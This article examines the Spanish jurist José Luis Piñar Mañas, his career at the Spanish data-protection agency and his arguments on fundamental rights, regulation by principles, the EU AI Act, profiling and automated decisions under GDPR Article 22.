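# José Luis Piñar Mañas on AI, algorithms and fundamental rights in Spanish law

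## José Luis Piñar Mañas's career and the law he works with

José Luis Piñar Mañas is a Spanish jurist and professor of administrative law at Universidad CEU San Pablo, a private university in Madrid. From 2002 to 2007 he directed the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), Spain's independent data-protection authority. Since then he has written and lectured on how digital technology affects fundamental rights, the rights that the Spanish Constitution or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees and that ordinary laws must respect.

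Piñar came to algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) through his work on personal data. In a February 2018 lecture, *Derecho e innovación tecnológica. Retos de presente y futuro* ("Law and technological innovation"), he surveyed big data, robotics, drones, smart cities and AI, and said that none of them is possible without data, AI least of all. His opinions on AI therefore draw on data-protection law, which he enforced for five years and later helped draft.

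### From administrative law to the data-protection agency

Administrative law governs how public bodies act and how citizens can challenge them. Piñar learned it from Eduardo García de Enterría, one of the founders of modern administrative law in Spain, and still presents himself as his pupil. In the 2018 lecture he read out a long passage by his teacher on the general principles of law because, he said, he could not put the point better himself.

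He graduated from the Complutense University of Madrid in 1979 and joined the Madrid bar the same year. His 1985 doctoral thesis, listed in Universidad Complutense de Madrid's *José Luis Piñar Mañas*, dealt with relations between the state and the regions in Italian law. The writer he cites most warmly on technology is an Italian jurist, Stefano Rodotà, who was the first head of Italy's data-protection authority. Little in his own early career had to do with computers. He won a prize in 1997 for a book on the law of foundations, written with Alicia Real Pérez, and advised the European Union on public contracts. He taught at the Complutense, took a chair at the University of Castilla-La Mancha and became dean of law there, and was later dean and vice-rector at CEU San Pablo.

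He became a data-protection lawyer through his work at the AEPD. According to *Dr José Luis Piñar*, a conference curriculum vitae whose latest entry is from 2023, he was also vice-chairman of the Article 29 Working Party from 2004 to 2007. *Prof. Dr. José-Luis Piñar is new Ethics Advisor in EoT*, a notice from Eyes of Things, a computer-vision project that he advised on ethics, dates the start of his vice-chairmanship to 2003. The Working Party was an advisory group in which the EU's national data-protection authorities agreed on how to interpret the law they shared. In 2003 he founded the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which brings together authorities from Spain, Portugal and Latin America, and he presided over it until 2007.

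Piñar has also presided over the public-law section of the General Codification Commission, the body of jurists that prepares draft legislation for the Ministry of Justice. According to his own CV, *Dr José Luis Piñar*, that section drafted the Spanish data-protection law. This would make him one of the few commentators on a statute to have chaired the group that wrote its first version, though the government and then parliament can rewrite such drafts.

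His standing comes from these offices and is highest in the areas they covered, data protection and the conduct of public bodies. He relies on others for the technology itself. In 2018, for example, he took his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, some time between 2030 and 2100, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had taken it from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson.

### Present posts and links with industry

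Piñar's most recent dated post is a modest one, a seat on the scientific committee of the AEPD's *Revista de Privacidad, Innovación y Tecnología* (2026), a peer-reviewed, open-access journal whose first issue the agency published in April 2026. He is listed as a former director of the agency, alongside two other former directors and the heads of the Basque, Catalan, Andalusian and Madrid authorities. The issue's special theme is AI, algorithmic governance and risks to fundamental rights, and it includes articles on discriminatory administrative algorithms, social scoring and the management of bias. Piñar wrote none of them, so his committee seat is a sign of esteem but not evidence of his opinions in 2026.

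According to his 2023 CV, he was at the time directing a master's degree in data protection at CEU San Pablo, a law review on digital law and innovation, and a project for the Ministry of Science on digital identity and neurorights (proposed rights that would protect the mind and brain data from technology). He had also served on government expert groups on digital rights.

His links with industry are open and longstanding. In 2012 Universidad CEU San Pablo created a chair in privacy, society and innovation that carries Google's name, and Piñar became its director. In *Cátedra Google de Privacidad, Sociedad e Innovación*, the university describes the chair as the first of its kind in Europe and says its main aim is to study the ethical and legal limits of technologies that process personal data. The university's report on the chair's first years, *Memoria 2012-2017 Cátedra Google*, opens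 with letters from the rector, Google's director of public policy for Spain and Portugal, and Piñar. By 2023 he was chairman of the board of the "South EU Google Data Governance Chair".

He also sat on the council of outside experts that advised Google on the right to be forgotten. Google set up the council after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in May 2014 that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results about them. That case began with an order the AEPD made in 2010, three years after Piñar left the agency.

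Piñar has also worked in legal practice. CMS's *José Luis Piñar*, an undated page from the Madrid office of an international law firm, lists him as a consultant to its technology, media and communications department. He was still "of counsel" there in 2023. An older biography, IAPP's *Jose-Luis Pinar*, from the international association of privacy professionals, lists him at his own firm, Piñar Mañas & Asociados. In 2018 he was data-protection officer for the national council of Spanish lawyers and vice-president of the jury at Autocontrol, the body through which Spanish advertisers police themselves. The Autocontrol post is relevant to his writing on self-regulation, the rules that companies or professions make for themselves.

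None of this shows that a sponsor or client shaped any of his opinions. His Google title appears on the cover of the 2018 lecture, in which he warned that advertising based on people's online behaviour may end up defining their personality from outside. One lecture cannot establish whether he was influenced, and his arguments have to be judged on their merits.

### *Sociedad digital y Derecho*

Later in 2018, the publishing arm of Spain's official state gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), published *Sociedad digital y derecho* ("Digital society and law"), edited by Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo and Piñar Mañas. De la Quadra-Salcedo is an administrative lawyer, like Piñar, and a former minister of justice.

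De la Quadra-Salcedo's own contribution, *Retos, riesgos y oportunidades de la sociedad digital* (2018), covers the challenges, risks and opportunities of the digital society in 65 pages (21–85). The library record for the whole volume has no list of chapters, and it does not show how the book came about, which contributors dealt with AI or algorithms, or what Piñar argued in a chapter of his own. Piñar co-directed the book, but its contents are not necessarily his opinions.

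### Data protection as a right of its own

Article 18 of the Spanish Constitution of 1978 protects honour, personal and family privacy, and a person's own image. Its fourth paragraph, which was more unusual for its date, requires the law to limit the use of computing so as to guarantee citizens' honour and privacy and the full exercise of their rights. Article 18.4 does not mention data protection, but Spain's Constitutional Court derived a right to data protection from it over some years. Piñar Mañas (2008) traced that development in *¿Existe la privacidad?* ("Does privacy exist?"), the lecture he gave to open CEU San Pablo's academic year.

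At first the Court treated data protection as a branch of privacy. In 1993 it held that a merely negative right to keep others out was not enough, and that people also need to be able to find out that a computer file on them exists, what it is for and who is responsible for it. Later in the decade, workers at RENFE, the state railway, brought claims over the company's use of data on their union membership. On 30 November 2000, the Court gave two judgments that Piñar regards as the turning point. In number 292/2000 it declared data protection a fundamental right that derives directly from the Constitution and is independent of privacy. This right gives people the power to control their own data by deciding which data to hand over to the state or a private party, knowing who holds them and for what purpose, and objecting.

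The right to privacy protects intimate information, whereas the newer right covers any personal data, including facts that are already public, if their use could affect the person. The Court reasoned that such data can be used to build a profile of someone's ideology, race, sexuality or finances. This reasoning also fits algorithms. A scoring system seldom needs secret information because it can work from many ordinary facts, and a right that covered only secrets would not protect people from that use of their data.

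Piñar derived the main rules of data protection from this idea of control. He argued in 2008 that anyone who processes personal data is by definition handling something that belongs to another person. The holder must therefore tell that person, have a legal ground for the use, keep to the purpose for which the data were collected, take no more than is proportionate and keep the data secure. The person needs rights to see the data, correct them, have them deleted and object to their use. But the law gives people less control than the word suggests, since a tax office, for example, does not need their consent. Piñar himself called consent the essential ground for interfering with someone's privacy, but added that it is not the only one.

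The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the same division, protecting private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Article 8 requires that data be used fairly, for specified purposes, and on the basis of consent or some other ground laid down by law, and that an independent authority supervise compliance. Since 2008 a Spanish organic law has required that the rights in the Constitution be read in line with the Charter as well.

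Both rights rest on Article 10 of the Constitution, which places human dignity and the free development of personality among the foundations of the political order. "Free development of personality" means, roughly, that people should be able to become who they are without someone else deciding it for them. The connection with data comes from Germany, where the Constitutional Court, ruling on a national census in 1983, derived a right to "informational self-determination" from dignity and free development. As Piñar Mañas reported the court's reasoning, people who cannot tell what others know about them lose some of their freedom to plan and decide, and someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a meeting may well stay at home. The court concluded that no piece of data is insignificant any longer once computers can combine data.

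Piñar has relied on this line of thought ever since. In 2008 he asked whether people who have been profiled can still be spontaneous, and so free. Ten years later he wrote that the power of algorithms to shape a person's identity "calls into question" the right to free development of personality. Although he calls it a right, nobody can bring a *recurso de amparo*, the special complaint to the Constitutional Court over fundamental rights, on Article 10 alone. Anyone making his argument in a Spanish court has to invoke another right as well, most obviously the one in Article 18.4.

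The American comparative lawyer James Whitman had argued that Europeans protect privacy for the sake of dignity, above all a person's public image, while Americans protect it for the sake of liberty, above all the home against the state. Piñar disagreed, replying that control over one's own information has been central to American thinking since Alan Westin's work of 1967, and that losing privacy undermines dignity and liberty alike on both continents. His reply is good on theory, but Whitman's subject was what the two legal systems protect, and Westin's scholarship is weaker evidence of that.

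### The GDPR, the LOPDGDD and the AEPD

The laws that Piñar cited in 2008, a 1995 EU directive and the 1999 Spanish act that implemented it, are no longer in force. The EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which has applied since May 2018. Unlike the directive, which each country had to turn into national law, the GDPR binds Spanish companies and town councils directly. Under Article 24, whoever decides how personal data is used must take measures suited to the risk and be able to demonstrate compliance.

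Spain nevertheless passed Organic Law 3/2018 of 5 December on data protection and digital rights (LOPDGDD). Under its first article, people exercise the fundamental right protected by Article 18.4 of the Constitution in accordance with both the GDPR and this law. The GDPR prevails where the two conflict. The LOPDGDD fills some gaps that the GDPR leaves to each country. For example, the GDPR sets 16 as the age at which a child can consent to an online service using their data but lets states go as low as 13, and Spain chose 14 in 2018. The LOPDGDD also lists digital rights that have no counterpart in the GDPR, such as an employee's right to disconnect outside working hours. Barrio Andrés (2021), in *Génesis y desarrollo de los derechos digitales*, treats the LOPDGDD as the law in which this new generation of rights is actually in force.

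The AEPD enforces both. Its constitutional basis dates from the other judgment of November 2000, number 290/2000, in which the Constitutional Court upheld a single agency with nationwide powers because a fundamental right must have the same content for everyone. Piñar, a former director of the agency, concluded from the Charter's requirement of independent supervision that no legal framework for data protection is acceptable without such an authority, however good its rules. The European Commission applied much the same test when it judged whether countries outside the EU protected data adequately.

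The agency investigates complaints and can fine companies. Under the LOPDGDD, it cannot fine most public bodies and can only declare an infringement and order corrections, which limits its power over algorithms used by the state. The GDPR also lets it issue warnings about processing that has not yet begun, as the AEPD (2026) did in October 2026 to two town councils planning video-surveillance systems with AI functions. Later that month, it advised users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, to set clear limits, grant no permanent authorisations and check what the agent keeps in its memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

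In September 2026, Arrilucea reported in the newspaper *Público* (*La UE planea convertir décadas de datos personales en combustible*, 2026) that the EU was trying to relax its data-protection law and that the Spanish government's AI plan ignored the subject. The EU's legislators can amend the GDPR by their ordinary procedure, but they cannot use it to change Article 8 of the Charter or the right the Constitutional Court found in Article 18.4.

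## Regulation by principles and the EU AI Act

In *Derecho e innovación tecnológica*, Piñar Mañas (2018) was unwilling to accept the view, common among lawyers who write about technology, that the law will always lag behind it. He asked whether law has to be a passive spectator of technical change, and devoted the middle of the lecture to a way of regulating that might last. The lecture is his fullest known statement on the subject. It predates the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, by six years, but the Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and is the obvious law on which to test his approach.

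### Why principles

Piñar used "disruptive" in the business scholar Clayton Christensen's sense, for technologies that break with what came before instead of improving it gradually. He said law had faced such breaks before. His main example was the French Revolution as his teacher García de Enterría had described it, when an old social order disappeared almost at once and jurists needed a new language of rights for what replaced it. He added that change is faster today and that advances in information technology drive further advances. He also noted that the Revolution's new words came from society and the law, whereas today's come from technology. This weakens his comparison, because the jurists of 1789 were helping to make the change.

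From this history he drew the rule of thumb that the newer and more specific the subject, the more the law should rely on principles. A provision written for one device becomes outdated when the device does, and legislators who respond to each new product improvise solutions that are obsolete before anyone has fully applied them. The lecture's list of technologies supports this. It runs from RFID tags and cookies, the worries of earlier years, to blockchain, wearables and augmented reality. Purpose limitation, the principle that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, covers personal data in all of them without amendment.

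The theory behind the rule comes from García de Enterría. The passage that Piñar Mañas read out dates from 1961, when his teacher García de Enterría was 38 and a candidate for a chair in Madrid. The jurist von Kirchmann had mocked legal scholarship by saying that three words from the legislator turn whole libraries into waste paper. García de Enterría replied that this never happened to the great jurists, because they had written about the principles that hold a legal order together. He also attributed the success of Roman law to its jurists, who he said were the first to reason from principles, since its statutes were perhaps no better than those of Lycurgus.

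The lecture's argument has a gap, because García de Enterría meant principles that jurists discover in the legal order as a whole, whether or not a statute states them, while the principles of data protection are mostly statutory. They are in Article 5 of the GDPR, which the EU legislator can amend with von Kirchmann's three words. Only those that also have a basis in the Charter or the Spanish Constitution are better protected. The lecture also does not list principles for AI, so a legislator who accepted its whole argument would still have to identify them.

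### Law, technology and ethics

Piñar took from Stefano Rodotà the question of how far law based on principles may go in imposing them. Rodotà wrote that an age of generally shared values had given way to a "polytheism of values". In his account, people who no longer agree on values ask the law for certainty whatever the consequences, and the law that provides it becomes somewhat authoritarian because it no longer reflects a common feeling. Piñar took a cautious position, saying that law should neither restrict technical progress nor leave the unscrupulous unchecked.

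He then turned to a book he says he often brings up, *Dialogo su diritto e tecnica* (2001), in which the jurist Natalino Irti and the philosopher Emanuele Severino disagree about whether law or technology rules. Irti holds that law is always the principle that orders whatever it regulates. Severino answers that technology "is destined to become the rule" and everything else the thing ruled. They are answering slightly different questions, since Irti is describing what a legal rule is and Severino is predicting who will have the power. A statute can still be written as a command even if engineers determine, in practice, what it can require.

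Piñar Mañas quoted the Spanish jurist José Esteve Pardo, who thought science was taking over large areas that law had controlled until very recently. Piñar Mañas concluded that laws are possible only if they go hand in hand with social and technological reality. He added ethics to the dialogue between law and technology, calling the result a "trilogue", because he thought law alone could not cope with the effects of innovation. His examples included research ethics committees and the ethics group advising the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU institutions. The group's report, then two weeks old, covered matters such as human dignity when people's autonomy is declining.

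Piñar Mañas said that ethics enters the law through principles. He did not say whose ethics, which is what a reader would most want to know given Rodotà's polytheism. Fundamental rights are one possible answer, since states have already agreed on them, but he did not propose this in the lecture.

### Self-regulation and Article 24 GDPR

A hospital or an advertiser cannot work out from general principles alone what to do day to day, so Piñar would let those concerned write some of the detailed rules. He traced the rise of self-regulation to the deregulation of the Reagan and Thatcher years and to the arrival in continental law of Anglo-American ideas such as accountability and compliance. He thought self-regulation indispensable in the digital field. In his model, the law sets the essential principles and the procedures that make them effective. Codes of conduct, professional codes and binding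 corporate rules then adapt the principles to particular cases without the delay of passing a law, and give the industry a share of responsibility for the result.

Piñar set two limits on self-regulation. A code counts as law only if it has some mechanism that binds those who write it or sign up to it. Otherwise it is a unilateral declaration with no legal effect on anyone else. He also said "there is no place for self-regulation" in defining fundamental rights. On this view, advertisers could use a code to settle how to word a request for consent, but not whether the law requires consent. Piñar was not a neutral observer, because he held a post at Autocontrol.

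Defining a right is harder to separate from adapting it than the lecture suggests. For example, a limit on how long a company may keep location data looks like a detail, but it can affect the substance of the right because data kept for long enough can show where someone worships.

His example of the new style of regulation was Article 24 of the GDPR, which requires data controllers to take "appropriate" measures and be able to prove compliance. Spain's older rules prescribed specific measures. A 2007 decree sorted files into three security levels and required, among many other things, that users change their passwords at least once a year. Security experts have since come to advise against routine password changes. Article 24 contains no list of measures that could become outdated, but companies can no longer rely on a checklist to show that they comply.

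Piñar Mañas admitted that open-ended duties give the supervisory authority, and even the courts, much more discretion. In return, he asked that they give fuller reasons for their decisions, especially when they impose penalties. This was a fair concession from a former head of the AEPD, since his old office gains both the discretion and the duty to justify how it is used.

### The questions he left open in 2018

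Piñar said little about AI itself in the lecture. Near the end he raised two questions about it that he said would take a lifetime, not a lecture, to answer: how the law should frame decision-making in legal relations, and what system of liability it would need. The forecast of human-level AI that he borrowed from Bostrom reflected its time and was already old, since it went back to a 2009 book.

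In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on civil liability for AI. García Mexía (2026), in *Carta del director*, reads the withdrawal as a sign that the EU institutions and the member states disagree on how to deal with the harm AI systems cause. A revised product-liability directive of 2024 partly fills the gap by treating software as a product, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It will help people injured by a defective system, but it will do much less for someone whom a system wrongly turns down for a job, because it compensates injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost opportunities.

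### The AI Act and its timetable

No known text or talk by Piñar assesses the AI Act. He edited a book on privacy, *Privacidad en un mundo global*, in 2023. In June 2024, a month before the Act's publication, he was scheduled to speak at a conference session on the personal data of migrants, travellers and patients, according to *Dr José Luis Piñar*. The following comparison between the Act and his 2018 model is therefore not his.

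The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use one in their work. It also sorts systems by risk. The articles and dates below come from the text published in July 2024.

| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires | Start date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; inferring employees' emotions at work | No use, with some narrow exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
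| High risk | Safety components of regulated products; listed uses in hiring, credit, benefits, policing and courts | Risk management, checks on data, logs, human oversight | 2 August 2026 for listed uses; 2 August 2027 for products |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific duties | None |

Any company that uses AI has had to make sure its staff know enough about it since the day the bans took effect, as Fieldfisher's *Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial* points out. Rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed in August 2025.

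In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would postpone the high-risk obligations to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. The legislators took up the proposal in 2026, so the current consolidated text is the place to check which dates apply.

### Where the Act fits his model

The Act is mainly a law about products. In *RGPD vs. RIA*, Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión (2024), two law students on placement at the Catalan data-protection authority, write that it regulates the conditions on which AI systems enter the EU market and, unlike the GDPR, does not set out to create rights for citizens. Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation of certain decisions, is one of the few exceptions they found.

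On its own, that would be a poor match for a theory that starts from fundamental rights, but Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR in force for any personal data that an AI system uses. Cippitani reads the Act as requiring compliance with the GDPR. Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión reviewed the 25 types of system on the Act's high-risk list and concluded that every one could involve personal data. The GDPR's principles will therefore usually apply to a high-risk system, with the Act's technical duties added to them, which is close to the layered arrangement Piñar described. Cotino (2026), the current head of the AEPD, made a related point in a November 2025 talk, describing data protection as an instrument that now serves to protect other fundamental rights in the digital world.

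Article 2(7) makes an exception for Article 10(5), which allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The GDPR generally forbids the use of such data, but a provider who wants to know whether a hiring system disadvantages an ethnic minority needs to know who belongs to it. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, not pass them on, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. These conditions apply the principles of necessity, purpose limitation and security, and are a good example of a detailed rule that a lawyer could have derived from them.

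Article 27 of the AI Act is the provision closest to Article 24 of the GDPR. Before first using most of the listed high-risk systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment must name the groups of people affected, the specific harms they risk, the human oversight planned and what the deployer will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer must notify the authority of the result but does not have to wait for approval. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database, which for most uses is open to the public. As Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión note, the same entry includes a summary of the data-protection impact assessment, which the GDPR does not require anyone to publish.

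### Where the Act strains it

Much of the Act is the kind of law Piñar warned against. It has 113 articles, thirteen annexes and 68 definitions. The Commission's first draft, of April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the legislators had to add one during the negotiations, in the course of which ChatGPT was released. Under that chapter, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that reflects the hardware of 2023 more than any danger. The drafters knew that such details would become outdated, so they let the Commission change the threshold and extend the list of high-risk uses without reopening the whole Act. This gives the executive power that Piñar, who also wanted to keep the law from becoming obsolete, would leave to principles and those who interpret them.

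Technical standards are the more serious difficulty. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. CEN and CENELEC, private associations in which industry experts do much of the work, write these standards at the Commission's request. For most of the listed uses, the provider then checks its own system without an outside auditor. If a standard set how far a hiring system's error rates may differ between men and women, that technical tolerance would largely determine how much unequal treatment the law allows. By Piñar's criterion, a private body should not make that decision.

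Defenders of the system can argue that it is not pure self-regulation, because the Commission orders the standards and decides whether to recognise them, the presumption is rebuttable, and a court can still apply the Charter. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in March 2024 it annulled the Commission's refusal to release several toy safety standards. This meets Piñar's demand that private rules have legal force, but not his demand that private bodies stay out of defining fundamental rights. A judge who has to rule on an error rate will probably look first at the standard.

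The Act also fails his other condition, though to a lesser extent. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. Without a mechanism to bind its signatories, such a code would be, in his terms, a declaration rather than a rule.

### Supervision in Spain

Spain set up a specialised body early, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), but it shares supervision with other authorities. The Act assigns the supervision of some high-risk systems, including those for policing and border control, to data-protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. Gavara Feijóo and Piedrafita Abión report that the European Data Protection Board, on which the national data-protection authorities sit, recommended that these authorities supervise the listed high-risk systems in general.

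Spain needs a law to divide the work between the authorities. Suarez Puga (2026) reports in *¿Regular Para Innovar?* that the government has approved a draft, and Cotino said in November 2025 that the bill on AI governance still had to settle which authorities were competent. Where personal data are involved, the AEPD can already act under the GDPR without waiting for this law. Piñar's model leaves much to the supervisor's judgement, so two agencies with wide discretion over the same system can reach incompatible conclusions, even if both reason well.

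### Does it leave people uncertain?

The most serious objection to regulation by principles is that nobody knows in advance what it requires. A small company can read Article 24 of the GDPR without learning whether its measures are "appropriate", yet it can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the regulation's basic principles. A citizen who suspects unfair treatment has no definite rule to cite. The objection also has constitutional weight in Spain, because Article 9.3 of the Constitution guarantees legal certainty and Article 25 allows punishment only for conduct that the law had already made an offence. Piñar accepts discretion in exchange for full reasons, but those reasons come after the decision, when the company has already spent its money or the citizen has already lost the flat.

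Piñar Mañas did not address the objection by name, but his lecture contains an answer. In the passage he read out, García de Enterría claims that reasoning from principles has proved, paradoxically, more certain than any closed code. When the facts change, a detailed rule, such as the requirement to change passwords every year, remains clear but requires the wrong thing. Piñar also proposed rules and binding codes to supply the detail that principles leave out.

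Events since 2018 give him some support. FPF's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2025* (2025), the report of a conference on EU privacy law, records an opening keynote that still called the GDPR the cornerstone of data protection and described targeted amendments on matters such as reporting by smaller companies. The Digital Omnibus then went further, proposing to change the definition of personal data, which is part of the GDPR's core.

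The AI Act's delays count against his argument, though. Legislators did reopen its high-risk rules before they took effect, much as he had predicted for detailed law, but the Commission's main reason for postponement was that the standards were late, not that technology had overtaken the rules. The Act's general requirements were in place, and companies said they could not apply them without the detail. The AEPD's president also asked for more detail in May 2026, calling for clearer rules than the Omnibus had first proposed on personal data for training AI and on sensitive data for reducing bias, according to ECIJA's *The AEPD requests "clear" regulations on the use of personal data* (2026). A company that has to put a system into service next year cannot wait the centuries that García de Enterría's Roman jurists had to make their principles certain.

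## Profiling and automated decisions

Piñar's main argument about algorithms is in one long paragraph of his 2018 lecture. It concerns companies that track people online to sell them things. Public bodies also use software to decide what people are entitled to, and Spanish and EU law gives people more to rely on against those decisions than against advertisers.

### How an algorithm can shape a person

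Piñar Mañas used online behavioural advertising as his example. A company records what someone does on the internet, works out their tastes, and shows them music, trips or products to match. The person will very probably be comfortable with this. That comfort is central to his argument, because people seldom object to an offer they like and may not notice that anyone has made a selection. But the selection makes it harder for them to come across other things that could have enriched their personality. In the long run, he said, this may define someone's personality from outside and make them "more controllable and malleable".

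Piñar made two factual claims here, that such systems narrow what people come across and that this narrowing changes who they become. His legal claim was that shaping people in this way threatens the free development of their personality. He hedged the factual claims with "may" and cited no study for them.

The evidence for the first is mixed. Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, found that people listened to a narrower range of music when they followed recommendations than when they chose for themselves. Users who broadened their listening over time did so by relying less on recommendations. This fits Piñar's account well, although people with narrow tastes may be more willing to let the service choose.

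Experiments on political content give less support to the second claim. During the 2020 US election, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the content that consenting users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in their attitudes. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site resembling YouTube, gave some of their nearly 9,000 participants slanted recommendations, and found only a small effect on opinions. But these experiments were short and measured political attitudes, while Piñar was describing effects on personality over many years, which are much harder to test.

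Piñar's complaint is better understood as one about who decides, so the legal claim does not depend entirely on algorithms narrowing people's choices. Until the early 1980s Spaniards had two television channels, both run by the state, and a teenager with a music app now has far more to choose from. If a small range of choice were the whole wrong, the app would be an improvement. Piñar contrasted an identity that comes from the person's own autonomy with one that others impose, and a company that secretly broadened its customers' tastes would be open to the same complaint. Parents, schools and shop windows also shape people, so the argument must explain how an algorithm differs. Part of the explanation in the lecture is that the algorithm works on each person separately and the person can hardly see it working.

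### The right to silence the chip

Piñar Mañas endorsed a remedy from Stefano Rodotà, the "right to silence the chip". It is the right to switch off a chip in a badge, or in any other device that people carry or keep in their car or home, to stop it from sending data to a particular recipient. Piñar Mañas's own example was that year's Dakar Rally, in which Carlos Sainz and 49 other drivers swallowed a pill containing a chip each morning so that a team could monitor their physical condition remotely. The drivers knew about the pill, but he worried that someone could use a similar system on people without their knowledge.

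He also compared modern surveillance to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate unseen. The comparison fits the chip better than the advertising. Bentham's prisoners behave because they know that a guard may be watching, whereas Piñar's internet user is at ease and changes without noticing. A right to switch something off helps people who feel watched much more than people who enjoy what they are being shown and have no reason to use the right.

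EU law has no right by the name Rodotà used, but several of its rules give part of the same protection. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must then stop, whatever its reasons. Since 2023 the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling. The act also bans advertising based on profiles of minors. This ban comes closest to meeting Piñar's concern because it applies without anyone having to object.

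### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22, the GDPR's specific rule on automated decisions, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Piñar did not mention it in the lecture. He had directed a collective volume on the GDPR in 2016, but no statement of his own on Article 22 has turned up.

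Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision. A company that builds a profile and does nothing with it still has to comply with the rest of the GDPR.

The decision must also be *solely* automated. An employer cannot escape the article by having someone click "approve" on every result. According to guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, on which Piñar had once served, the person reviewing the result must have the authority and competence to change it. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this is so. Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, finds both the GDPR and the AI Act inadequate on the quality of human oversight and the place of human supervisors within an organisation. Reviewers who have two minutes per file, and whose manager questions every departure from the software's advice, have formal authority to change results but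 little practical freedom to use it.

The next element is the decision's effect, which must be legal or similarly significant. Losing a benefit or having a contract cancelled is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble includes two examples of similarly significant effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

The three exceptions allow such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. Other articles of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

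These are the elements of the 2016 text. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would reword the article as a list of the cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. The consolidated text shows what is now in force.

### Credit scores before the EU's Court of Justice

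The leading judgment on Article 22, the Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea's *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Sala Primera)* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

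ECIJA's *Scoring y el plazo de conservación de datos* (2024) describes the question before the Court as whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party's choice to make, perform or end a contract depends decisively on it. The Court held that it is. Otherwise the applicant would have been left without an explanation, since the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the scoring company would have had no duty to explain it. The ruling covers only scores on which the third party relies heavily, and a national court still has to establish whether the bank did so.

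In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated check found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula alone would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected material to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

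### Why most advertising escapes the article

Neither judgment helps much with Piñar's own example. An advertising system works without human involvement, and one could call its choice of advertisement a decision. But seeing an advertisement for walking boots changes nobody's legal position, and its effect is hard to compare with that of being refused a loan.

The Working Party adopted the final version of its guidelines on 6 February 2018, two days before Piñar gave his lecture. It thought targeted advertising would not typically have a significant effect, and gave the example of a fashion shop advertising to women in a certain age group in Brussels. It allowed for exceptions where the profiling is intrusive or the advertiser exploits a known weakness, for instance by repeatedly showing gambling advertisements to someone in financial difficulty.

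The harm Piñar described builds up from thousands of individually trivial advertisements and suggestions, but Article 22 applies to one decision at a time. A lawyer could argue that the whole series amounts to a single significant effect, but would have to prove what it did to the client's personality, and the research described above would be of little help. The rules on consent and objection are more promising. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook, in a case on its use of personal data, and made it very difficult for a social network to justify personalised advertising without users' consent. This protects people's control over their data, which Piñar has defended since 2008, but they can still consent to the personalisation he feared.

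### Automated administrative action

No text by Piñar on algorithms in public administration has turned up. In 2014 he edited a book on transparency, access to information and data protection. The BOSCO case later involved all three subjects, but the book predates the program at issue.

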